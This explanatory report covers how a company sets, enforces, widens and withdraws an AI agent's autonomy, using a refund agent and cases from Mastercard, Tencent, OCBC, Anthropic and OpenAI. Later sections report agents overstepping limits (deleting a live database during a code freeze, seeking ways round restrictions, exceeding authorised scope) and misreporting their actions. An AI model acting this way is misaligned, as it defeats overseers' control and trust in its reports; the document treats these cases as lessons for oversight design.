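2. Data scientists add test results, and lawyers add legal limits and conditions.
3. Someone who gains nothing from an early launch looks for weaknesses in the proposal.
4. A named person with authority over the budget accepts the residual risk, asks for changes or refuses.

Suppose the product owner proposes Decide mode with a 24-hour hold on payments. In the earlier cost comparison, this cost $6.23 per refund, and Recommend mode cost $7.42. The comparison assumed that reviewers catch 50% of errors and overturn 1% of correct outputs. The data scientist has since tested the reviewers, who caught 98 of 196 errors and overturned 47 of 4,704 correct outputs, so both rates were about right. But the figure for Decide also assumes that the 15% of refunds the agent flags contain 70% of its errors, which nobody has tested. The lawyer accepts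 either mode for full payments.

A risk manager from the finance department then asks what would happen if the flags were no better than chance, a question that a product team with a launch date to meet has little reason to ask. In that case, the flagged 15% would contain only 15% of the errors, and Decide would cost $8.03 per refund. The proposal would save $1.19 per refund if the flags work as assumed, but cost 61 cents more than Recommend if they are useless.

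The chief operating officer chooses Recommend for six months and asks the data scientist to test the flags in the meantime. Before accepting the residual risk, she also has to consider refunds outside this class, because the executives' limit of $20,000 a month covers all wrong refunds. Small refunds already account for about $14,400. Reviewers miss half the errors in large refunds, which costs about $4,000 per 1,000 refunds, or $4,800 at 1,200 a month. The total of about $19,200 is within the limit but leaves little room for growth.

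Ghanem argues that the person who accepts residual risk should be independent of the team that builds or operates the system. He also argues that only people should make several later decisions, including whether to replace a model, disable a safeguard or change the limits within which a system may act alone. At the retailer, the product owner is still responsible for the agent's performance, but the chief operating officer accepts the risk. In a company of ten people, the founder may have to do both jobs, and a colleague who works on another product could challenge the founder's decisions.

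### Matching the review to the risk

If every new delivery message needed all four steps, the chief operating officer would have little time for other work. Large companies therefore sort proposals first and review the riskier ones more thoroughly.

According to PDPC, the payments company Mastercard had two routes for proposed uses of AI in 2020. Staff gave each one an initial risk score, based on factors such as the data involved, the effect on individuals and the fit with corporate initiatives. They also looked for ways to reduce the risk. High-risk projects went to a Governance Council, while low-risk ones went to model development without a review. The head of Mastercard's AI centre chaired the council, which included the chief data, privacy and information security officers, data scientists and business representatives. The data and privacy officers checked that the data suited the purpose,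 that the purpose was ethical and that the project team had done enough to reduce any harm to individuals.

The first score matters a great deal because there are only two routes, and a project that wrongly scores low never reaches the council. Strategic fit, one of the factors, is also a poor guide to risk, since a project can fit the company's strategy perfectly and still harm customers.

Mastercard has since expanded the first step. According to Dataversity's *Operationalizing AI Governance at Mastercard*, a product owner must complete a scorecard before anyone builds a system or signs a contract for one. The owner must state, among other things, whether the system can make decisions itself. John Hearty, who leads AI governance at the company, tells teams to assume a possible risk is present until they have evidence that they have dealt with it, whereas in Canada's questionnaire unknown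 risks count as absent.

The council also calls on the head of human resources or senior lawyers only when a use warrants it, according to The CFO's *How Mastercard’s finance engine operationalized AI governance* (2026). This saves their time, but someone without legal training may have to recognise that a proposal needs a lawyer. For generative AI, Mastercard uses software that notifies reviewers in legal, security, privacy and other departments when a product owner submits a proposal. Credo AI, the vendor, says the software also records the reviewers' comments and the product owner's acknowledgement of their guidance.

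MSD, the pharmaceutical company with five levels of agency, gives its 75,000 employees three routes for having an agent reviewed. According to IMDA, agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those at the middle levels need an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the specialists who oversee the company's overall IT design, with testing where appropriate. MSD doesn't consider monitoring enough for the highest levels, so it is building software that checks agents' actions against company policy as they run. It won't enable those levels until the software is in place.

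MSD's approach helps with choosing a control level, because a team that wants more autonomy for its agent knows it will face a heavier review. But an agent with little freedom can still do serious harm if its one task is closing accounts. The retailer should therefore choose the review route by the severity of possible harm as well as by autonomy. Order-status messages could take a light route involving only the product owner and a data scientist, while account closures would need the full sequence even in Recommend mode.

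Neither Mastercard nor MSD has published how many proposals its reviewers refused, how often they changed a control level or whether the reviews prevented any errors. Mastercard's published figures concern workload. The number of AI systems its governance team had to assess doubled every year until 2024, when it grew by 60%. The team has five people. The CFO credits the process with keeping customers but gives no data. MSD's account includes no results. The two cases show that large companies can run tiered reviews, but not that these companies set the right thresholds.

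A review also has no effect on a system that nobody submits. Hearty told a conference that in early 2022, people at Mastercard were launching or buying AI systems without always telling his team. He focused on making compliance easy, for example by working with developers on a shared bias-testing tool. The retailer could enforce review more firmly by having its payment system reject any agent without an approved decision record.

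### Settling disagreements

The people who review a proposal need some power to stop it. But if everyone could veto anything, the most cautious person would always choose the mode, so it is better to limit each veto to its holder's field. The lawyer could block a mode that she considers unlawful, and the head of security could block a launch while a known attack would let someone steal money. The data scientist could delay a launch until the tests cover the proposed use. On other matters they could object, but the chief operating officer would decide.

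An executive shouldn't overrule a lawyer on whether something is legal, although she can ask for a second opinion. She can overrule an objection about cost or inconvenience, but she should write down why. PDPC similarly says that departures from a company's own values should be conscious decisions with a documented rationale.

Many disagreements don't need an executive. For example, the argument over the refund agent's flags is about a fact, so the data scientist can settle it with a test. An executive should step in when people disagree about how much loss to accept, or when the team hasn't resolved a dispute within a set time, such as five working days. Anyone who objects should say what evidence would change their mind, so the product owner knows what to do next.

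The company also needs a rule for what happens until the decision is made. If the product is new, employees can keep doing the work as before. If it is already running, it can stay in its current mode unless the objection concerns harm that is happening now, in which case the company should restrict the agent until someone decides. More human approval isn't always the best restriction. If the retailer moved every small refund into Recommend mode, reviewers would get hundreds of requests a day and have time for only some of them. A lower payment limit might protect the retailer with less delay.

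The deadline matters because any interim rule favours one side, and that side then has no reason to hurry. This is the product owner if the agent keeps running, or the objector if the agent has already been restricted.

### One accountable owner or a committee

A single owner can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. Ghanem adds that people choose more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In a committee, each member can assume that another member has checked the difficult part. People may also avoid the process if the committee meets only once a month.

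No single executive knows the law, the test data and the security risks well enough to spot every weak argument. An executive may also have a sales target that could influence the decision. A committee that sees many products can notice when two teams have given similar actions different levels of human control, and it keeps its knowledge when one member leaves.

Committees aren't necessarily independent, however. At CUJO AI, a network software company described in PDPC's framework, a Research Board approves the development and deployment of AI. Its members are the chief technology officer, the head of labs and the chief data scientist. The chief technology officer also oversees the four technical teams that build and deliver the systems, and sits on the group that checks the models before deployment. The board may well make good technical decisions, but it has no lawyer or customer representative,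 and the chief technology officer is partly judging his or her own department's work.

For most companies, the best arrangement is a committee that questions the proposal and one person who signs it. The committee's objections go into the record, so the signatory can't later claim that nobody warned her. If she routinely signs whatever the committee recommends, though, the committee is effectively making the decision. The retailer could check for this by asking her to explain a few recent decisions without her notes.

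### The decision record

A decision record sets out what the company chose, why, and what would make it reconsider. The retailer needs one for each action class. The example below covers large refunds. A real record would give people's names as well as their jobs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Paying refunds over $50 in full. Refusals and reductions have a separate record. |
| Mode | Recommend |
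| Reasons | Expected cost is $7.42 per refund, against $8.00 in Autonomous mode. Decide may be cheaper, but only if the agent's flags work. |
| Evidence | The agent got 40 of 1,000 past refunds wrong. Reviewers caught 98 of 196 errors and overturned 47 of 4,704 correct outputs. |
| Rejected alternatives | Autonomous, because it costs more. Decide with a 24-hour hold, because it could cost anything from $6.23 to $8.03. |
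| Dissent | The product owner believes that the flags are good enough and that reviews will delay honest customers. |
| Residual risk | Reviewers will miss about half the errors, at a cost of about $4,000 per 1,000 refunds. |
| Owner | The product owner answers for the agent's performance. The chief operating officer accepted the residual risk on 12 October 2026. |
| Expiry date | 12 April 2027. If nobody renews the decision, employees take over these refunds. |
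| Triggers for earlier review | A new model or payment tool; an error rate below 3.4%; a reviewer catch rate below 43%; more than 1,400 large refunds a month; a relevant change in the law |

The numerical triggers come from the decision. The error rate and catch rate triggers are the break-even points between Recommend and Autonomous. The volume trigger is 1,400 large refunds a month, because wrong refunds would then reach the executives' limit. With a vague trigger such as "significant change in performance", people would argue about whether it had happened.

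Teams are most likely to leave out the rejected alternatives and the dissent, because both can look like unresolved issues. But if they are recorded and the flags pass their test in January, the next product owner will know at once which option to reopen. Without that record, she might repeat the whole analysis or assume that her predecessors found something wrong with Decide mode.

An expiry date is useful only if something happens when it passes. In this case, the agent loses access to large refunds, so the product owner has a strong reason to arrange a review in time. A reminder a month beforehand would also help, since an unexpected expiry could leave customers waiting.

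IMDA recommends defining which changes in technology, business conditions, performance and regulation trigger a review, then matching the depth of the review to the change. A small rewording of the agent's instructions might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. The retailer should still rerun its standard tests after a rewording, because a sentence that makes the agent friendlier could also make it more generous.

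### Turning the mode into permissions

Recording the decision doesn't enforce it, and telling the agent to "ask a reviewer before paying more than $50" may not either, because the agent can ignore instructions. IMDA notes that such instructions also tend to vary from one user to another, whereas a company can define a system-level control once and apply it everywhere.

Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The user recovered the data from a backup. In response, the company behind the agent separated test data from live data automatically, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

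For large refunds, the retailer's payment service could enforce Recommend mode as follows:

1. The agent submits the order number, the customer and the proposed amount.
2. The payment service sees that the amount is over $50 and puts the request in a reviewer's queue.
3. The reviewer approves it from her own account, which the agent can't use.
4. The service pays only if the order, customer and amount match what she approved. It records and rejects anything else.

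The $50 limit should apply to the total refunded on each order. If it applied to each payment, the agent could pay a $90 refund as two payments of $45. Each approval should also work only once. Before launch, the retailer should have someone try to break these rules, for example by asking a test agent to pay $51 without approval.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, uses digital credentials to limit what its payroll agent can do. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Because the credential covers only one payroll cycle, the director has to renew the agent's authority every month. Terminal 3 sells this technology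 and provided this account itself, and it didn't report how often the hardware blocked an action.

Fixed rules work well for amounts, accounts and tools, but some risks are harder to define. For example, no simple rule will cover every insulting message to a customer. IMDA accepts that a second AI model may be the better safeguard for such risks, although it will miss some cases.

#### Tencent's coding assistant

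A system that asks for approval too often will exhaust its reviewers. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent developed and its engineers use, has different default permissions for different actions:

| Action | Default in CodeBuddy |
|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Running a system command | Approval, which lasts permanently for the project or command |
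| Fetching something from the web | Approval |
| Using an outside tool | Rules that allow the action, ask first or deny it, plus a trust check when the user connects a new tool server |

Users or their organisations can change the default for each project. An internal documentation site might allow routine edits, while a project with access to customer data would need stricter settings. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language, so that an engineer knows what she is approving.

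How long an approval lasts is as important as the approval itself. Once an engineer permanently approves a command, CodeBuddy can run it again without asking, so a single click can move that command out of Recommend mode for the rest of the project. Tencent limits this risk by monitoring commands as they run. For example, if an engineer has approved a command that downloads documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

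An engineer who can loosen her own settings will be tempted to do so when a deadline is close, so a company that uses such a tool should set a minimum level of human control that individual users can't change. Tencent's case study doesn't report how often engineers refuse a request or how many harmful commands the monitoring catches.

#### OCBC's source-of-wealth tool

The Singapore bank OCBC limits its agent by giving it only part of a job. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, has to check where wealthy customers' money came from. The agent extracts information from documents such as tax returns and company reports, then drafts a memo. According to IMDA's case study, it performs only narrow tasks, starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and has no authority to accept a customer. People review its work after it has assessed the financial documents, and they approve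 the final memo.

Bank of Singapore (2025) said that writing the report now takes one hour instead of ten days, with greater accuracy and consistency, but it gave no error rates in its announcement. Faster writing also makes the review more important, because an employee who spent ten days on a customer's documents would probably have noticed things she could miss when reviewing a finished draft.

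IMDA's case study says that OCBC's agent doesn't initiate actions itself, but OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* says that it "independently initiates and coordinates tasks". Both could be true if a workflow starts the agent and the agent then chooses its own steps. A decision record should state what starts the agent and whether it chooses its own steps, since an engineer who read only one of the descriptions might give it the wrong permissions. OCBC also says that the agent continually refines its behaviour, so the bank would need to decide how much change triggers a new review.

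### When no approver can be reached

A checkpoint needs a rule for what happens when no one answers an approval request. IMDA recommends denial by default, meaning the system blocks an action if the approval process fails, whether because a supervisor is unreachable or because an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. For large refunds, the payment service would hold the money if the reviewer were ill or the approval screen stopped working. A request that expired after two hours would count as refused.

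Decide mode needs a similar rule, because the agent can act before anyone responds. If the retailer has no supervisor between midnight and six, the payment service should at midnight withdraw the agent's permission to use Decide mode, and queue those actions until morning. It could check who is logged in rather than rely on the staff rota, since a scheduled supervisor may be off sick.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. A customer who is owed $300 may need it for rent, and leaving her request in a queue all weekend does not help her. The retailer should name a deputy for each reviewer, alert a manager when a request has waited too long and tell the customer what is happening. The 24-hour pause on suspicious accounts already has a safe default because it ends automatically if nobody acts.

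Some actions can't wait for a person to approve them. *Response to Consultation*, Mastercard's submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), argues that reviewing every purchase by a shopping agent may not be feasible. It recommends strict permissions, continuous monitoring and deterministic fallbacks, which are fixed rules that take over when an agent fails. Although Mastercard stands to earn money from such purchases, the problem it describes is real.

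Ghanem wants an accountable person to set the limits for such actions in advance and someone to audit the actions later. Under limits like these, the refund agent could pause refunds on a suspicious account at three in the morning but not close the account.

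## Widening or withdrawing autonomy after launch

The retailer's decision on large refunds expires on 12 April 2027, but the facts behind it could change much sooner. The agent's supplier may replace the model. Customers returning unwanted Christmas presents will give different reasons from customers with broken kettles. More people may use the chat once they hear that it pays refunds quickly, and fraudsters may learn which claims the agent approves. Volumes can rise fast. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that coding agents are now active in a share of GitHub projects more than twice as large as in late 2025.

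The first control level is therefore provisional, even if the company chose it well. The retailer needs to know what evidence would justify giving the agent more autonomy, and who can take autonomy away when something goes wrong.

### Four stages of autonomy

A cautious company can widen an agent's autonomy in four stages:

1. The agent runs without effect. It processes live requests, but its outputs go into a log while employees decide the cases as before. Engineers often call this shadow mode.
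2. The agent moves to Recommend mode.
3. It moves to Decide mode for a few narrow action classes.
4. It moves to Autonomous mode for some of those classes, with regular audits.

While the agent runs without its decisions taking effect, the retailer can compare it with its own staff. Suppose the agent and the employees disagree on 70 of 1,000 requests. An experienced colleague settles each one without knowing which answer came from the agent, and finds that the agent was wrong in 40 and the employee in 30. She should also check some of the cases where they agreed, since both may have misread the same policy. The retailer can't learn from this stage whether reviewers will become careless once the agent does the first reading, so it still needs a reviewer test.

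| Step | Evidence that should justify it |
|---|---|
| From no effect to Recommend | The agent's error rate is acceptable for each important group of customers, and reviewers catch enough planted errors on the real approval screen |
| From Recommend to Decide | The agent flags enough of its own errors, supervisors cancel planted wrong payments in time, and cancelling them recovers most of the loss |
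| From Decide to Autonomous | The company can bear the errors with nobody watching, the technical limits survive attempts to break them, and audits can detect a rise in errors |

For large refunds, the step from Recommend to Decide depends on how many of the errors are in flagged refunds, which nobody had tested when the chief operating officer made her decision. By the earlier cost formula, Decide with a 24-hour hold is cheaper only if the flagged 15% of refunds contain at least 34% of the errors. The data scientist can test this while reviewers still check every refund. If 50 of 100 errors are among the flagged refunds, the estimate is 50%, give or take about ten percentage points, and even 40% would be enough. Finding 100 errors takes about 2,500 refunds, or two months' worth. Experienced employees would have to recheck them, because the ordinary reviewers miss half the errors.

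Audits of autonomous mode need to be large enough to reveal a change in the error rate. If 2% of small refunds are normally wrong and auditors recognise every error, a random audit of 400 refunds a month should find about eight errors, or about 16 if the error rate doubled. An alarm set at 14 errors would go off in nearly three-quarters of months at the doubled rate and in about 3% of normal months. At four minutes per refund, the audit would take about 27 hours a month.

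The company should also wait for late evidence. A refund that looks correct may turn out to be fraudulent when the same photograph appears in another claim three weeks later. Bosch and colleagues found that judging a system by its outcomes works well when feedback is quick, and poorly when feedback is weak or delayed. The retailer could count a refund as correct only after, say, 60 days without a complaint or a fraud report.

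### Widening access before changing the mode

A company can also limit its exposure without changing modes. IMDA suggests controlling a rollout by restricting who can use the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began introducing coding assistants in phases in October 2025. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, and only on non-critical systems that held less data. The assistants couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks. The second phase adds developers in other agencies, then outside contractors.

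GovTech also lets users choose a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can run some commands without asking for approval each time. This gives the agent more autonomy only where its mistakes can do less damage. IMDA's account shows how an organisation can stage a rollout, but it includes no incident or error rates, so readers can't judge from it whether GovTech moved at the right speed.

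Some companies plan to remove a control without saying what evidence would justify it. Stability Solutions, a data company in IMDA's case studies, has employees vet messages from outsiders before they reach its public-facing agent. It expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. Without a threshold, the company may drop the check during a busy week, before the agent is reliable enough.

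### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose the retailer audits 300 independent cases and finds no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is q, the probability of seeing none in n cases is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the true rate were 1%, the chance of a clean run of 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance would be even lower at a higher rate, so the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, the same limit that the earlier rule of thumb gives.

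This may be enough for small refunds. If a serious error means losing the full $50, an error rate of 1% costs at most 50 cents per refund on average. But it is weak support for closing accounts automatically, because at five closures a day, a 1% rate would mean about 18 honest customers a year losing their accounts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases, or 600 days of closures, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. For a rare and serious action, a company may never collect enough evidence to justify autonomy. For EU customers, the law would still require meaningful review even if the results were perfect, unless an exception applied.

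Even the 1% limit depends on several conditions:

- The cases must be independent. Three hundred complaints about one faulty batch of kettles are closer to a single test repeated 300 times.
- The auditors must recognise serious errors. If they catch only half, 300 clean audits support a limit of about 2%.
- The team can't start counting again after every failure. With a true rate of 1%, ten separate attempts would produce at least one clean run of 300 about 40% of the time.
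- The agent must stay the same. Cases from before a model update say little about the new model.

A single serious error in 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The retailer would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further serious errors, to bring the limit back below 1%. It should set these rules before the audit begins, because a team that misses promotion by one error will easily find a reason to exclude that error.

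### How autonomy grows in use

The best data on how people change their oversight of AI agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code, and other agents built on its models. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn approvals off.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

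Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. This resembles a move from Recommend mode to Decide mode. The change could also come partly from the default settings, since every user starts with approvals on and can only move toward fewer, and partly from selection, since people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it.

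The interruptions are only limited evidence of oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

The longest periods of independent work also grew. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits and the product's design mattered as well as the models' abilities.

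People were less involved in harder work done by other companies' agents. Anthropic used Claude to classify the data, and it found some human involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a human when none was involved. People may supervise complex work less because it has too many steps to approve, but based on a risk assessment, it would often need more supervision.

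The agent can also bring people back into a task by asking them questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic trains it to do this, but acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments. A retailer can welcome such questions from its refund agent without treating them as a checkpoint.

Almost all the practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed in March and April 2026 described human approval as the current default, and many expected to move towards supervising. One consultant on underwater vehicles wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally" release them as confidence grew. Others face limits that greater confidence won't remove. One bank requires a human in the loop for every AI system, and a defence practitioner said that national law rather than technical ability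 prevented his organisation from going further.

These interviews record what 18 experienced people expect, but they don't test whether it will work. Bosch and colleagues argue that an agent's authority should match the testing, containment and human skill around it, and they reject the idea that more autonomy is a sign of a more mature organisation.

### Earned autonomy and drift

Two companies can end up with the same share of unreviewed actions for different reasons. One widened its agent's autonomy deliberately, after the product owner proposed Decide mode for a particular action class, the data scientist tested it and an executive accepted the risk. In the other, the agent's autonomy grew through drift because employees got tired of clicking "approve".

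Anthropic's figures don't show whether an engineer who turns off approvals after 200 sessions has learned exactly where the agent is reliable or has stopped paying attention because nothing has gone wrong yet. Turning off every approval also means that someone who has good reason to trust the agent's file edits may let it run system commands without approval too.

At the retailer, oversight could drift without anyone changing a setting. A supervisor who used to open every flagged refund might start reading only the summaries, then only those for the largest refunds, while the decision record would still list the mode as Decide. The retailer could check for this by comparing the recorded mode with what employees do each month, including how many flagged cases they open and how many planted errors they catch.

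When many employees try to avoid the same approval, the company should find out why before it tightens the rules. For example, if reviewers have approved 5,000 refunds of exactly $12 for late delivery and audits find almost no errors, the approval step may be a waste of time. The product owner could then propose a new action class for those refunds. The employees would have helped identify a good candidate for autonomy, but someone else would still have to test the change and accept the risk.

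Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather they focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The research on inattentive reviewers supports part of this argument, but Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers use it with fewer interruptions. Its evidence also comes mainly from software, where people can test code by running it, which a supervisor can't do with an account closure.

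### Moving back without a meeting

A company should be able to withdraw autonomy faster than it grants it. An unnecessary restriction usually just delays some work, while an agent that keeps making harmful payments until Thursday's committee meeting could do far more damage. The retailer can therefore agree in advance on what triggers a withdrawal and let the people on duty act on it.

| Trigger | Immediate restriction | Who or what may impose it |
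|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The agent runs without effect until it passes the standard tests | The payment service, automatically |
| The agent gains a new tool | The tool stays disabled until someone has tested it and approved its use | The engineer responsible for permissions |
| The cases change, for example if translated requests double | The unfamiliar cases go to experienced employees | The data scientist |
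| A serious incident occurs, such as repeated payments to one fraudster | The agent stops paying refunds | Any supervisor or security employee on duty |
| Reviewers' catch rate falls below 43% | The payment limit falls, and experienced employees take over the larger refunds | The product owner |

If reviewers have stopped noticing errors, a lower payment limit protects the retailer better than sending them more refunds to check.

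IMDA suggests holding minor automatic alerts for a scheduled review, stopping the agent temporarily for serious ones, and shutting it down and switching to a fallback after a catastrophic failure. The retailer might let a supervisor pause the agent for up to 24 hours on suspicion alone. She shouldn't have to prove that she was right, or she may wait too long next time. Restoring autonomy should take more authority than withdrawing it, so only the chief operating officer, who accepted the original risk, could end a restriction after a serious incident.

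The retailer should also keep an earlier, tested version of the agent, along with its instructions and settings, so that it can go back to that version if necessary. The defence practitioner told Bosch and colleagues that when his organisation's system was manipulated in an internal test, the only remedy was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

It also needs people. Checking all 900 daily refunds would take eight reviewers, who may have left or moved to other jobs after a year of automation. IMDA warns that employees can lose the basic skills they need to run a process by hand if an agent fails. An engineering lead at a bank told Bosch and colleagues that people who hand their thinking to AI become unable to judge its output. The retailer could have employees decide 5% of refunds without the agent, which would take about three hours a day and also supply fresh cases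 for testing.

### Two restrictions at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew and later restored a model's autonomy within the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it had given limited internal access to a model that could work on open-ended problems for very long periods. The model often looked for a way around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. Tests before deployment hadn't revealed this behavior.

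Some of the model's actions looked acceptable individually but together produced a result nobody would have approved. This is a weakness of any system that asks for approval one action at a time. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and gave users a clearer view of its work. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

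Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include a catch rate. A replay is also an imperfect test, because the model may not attempt the same thing twice. Still, the retailer should copy the sequence after an incident: run the cases that caused it through the repaired agent, add them to its standard tests and restore autonomy to a small group first. OpenAI doesn't say who had the authority to pause access, and the retailer would need to settle that beforehand.

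Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped another model's planned October launch after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

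The same model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain says it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A retailer could face the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because an agent that tries harder to resolve complaints may also try harder to get round a payment limit.

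The press reports include no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the threshold was sensible. But the case does show that relying on an agent's own reports is risky, so the retailer should audit refunds using the payment service's log rather than the agent's description of what it paid.

### Whether full autonomy should be the goal

Not every agent needs to progress through the four stages to Autonomous mode. According to Anthropic's summary, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents at all, because risk increases with autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers should match to the use and the user. Their highest level, at which the user only observes, is an option for some tasks rather than a target.

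Experience with long-running models somewhat supports a prohibition. A good record covers only situations that have already occurred, and OpenAI's model behaved in ways that testing had not revealed. People noticed this behavior because access to the model was limited and monitored. When people are no longer involved in individual cases, they have fewer chances to discover that the tests were inadequate.

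A general ban is harder to justify for narrow tasks. If the refund agent can pay at most $50 per order and a daily limit caps the total, its worst mistakes are fairly predictable. An agent that can browse the web, write programs and choose its own methods can cause harm in far more ways. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with broad access to a user's applications, IMDA advises against long periods without supervision.

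Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether "fully autonomous" describes one bounded action or an agent with wide powers. A product can issue small refunds autonomously and still have strict limits and a working off-switch. The case for a prohibition is much stronger for an agent with wide powers, because nobody can list the serious errors to look for, let alone audit enough cases of each.

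Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to govern agents at every level up to full autonomy. An independent body would assess an agent and give its developer a certificate describing how it behaves. Other developers could use the certificate to assess risks, design safeguards and decide how their own agents should interact with it. A retailer buying a refund agent, for example, would no longer have to rely entirely on the supplier's claims.

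A certificate would still leave most of the decision to the retailer, because it would describe the agent but not the retailer's refund policy, customers or reviewers. The next model update could also make it outdated, so the certifying body would have to specify which version it had tested and when the certificate expired. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" who approves an agent's actions can be another AI agent, so a buyer who wants a person to approve refunds would have to check that "user" in the certificate means a person.
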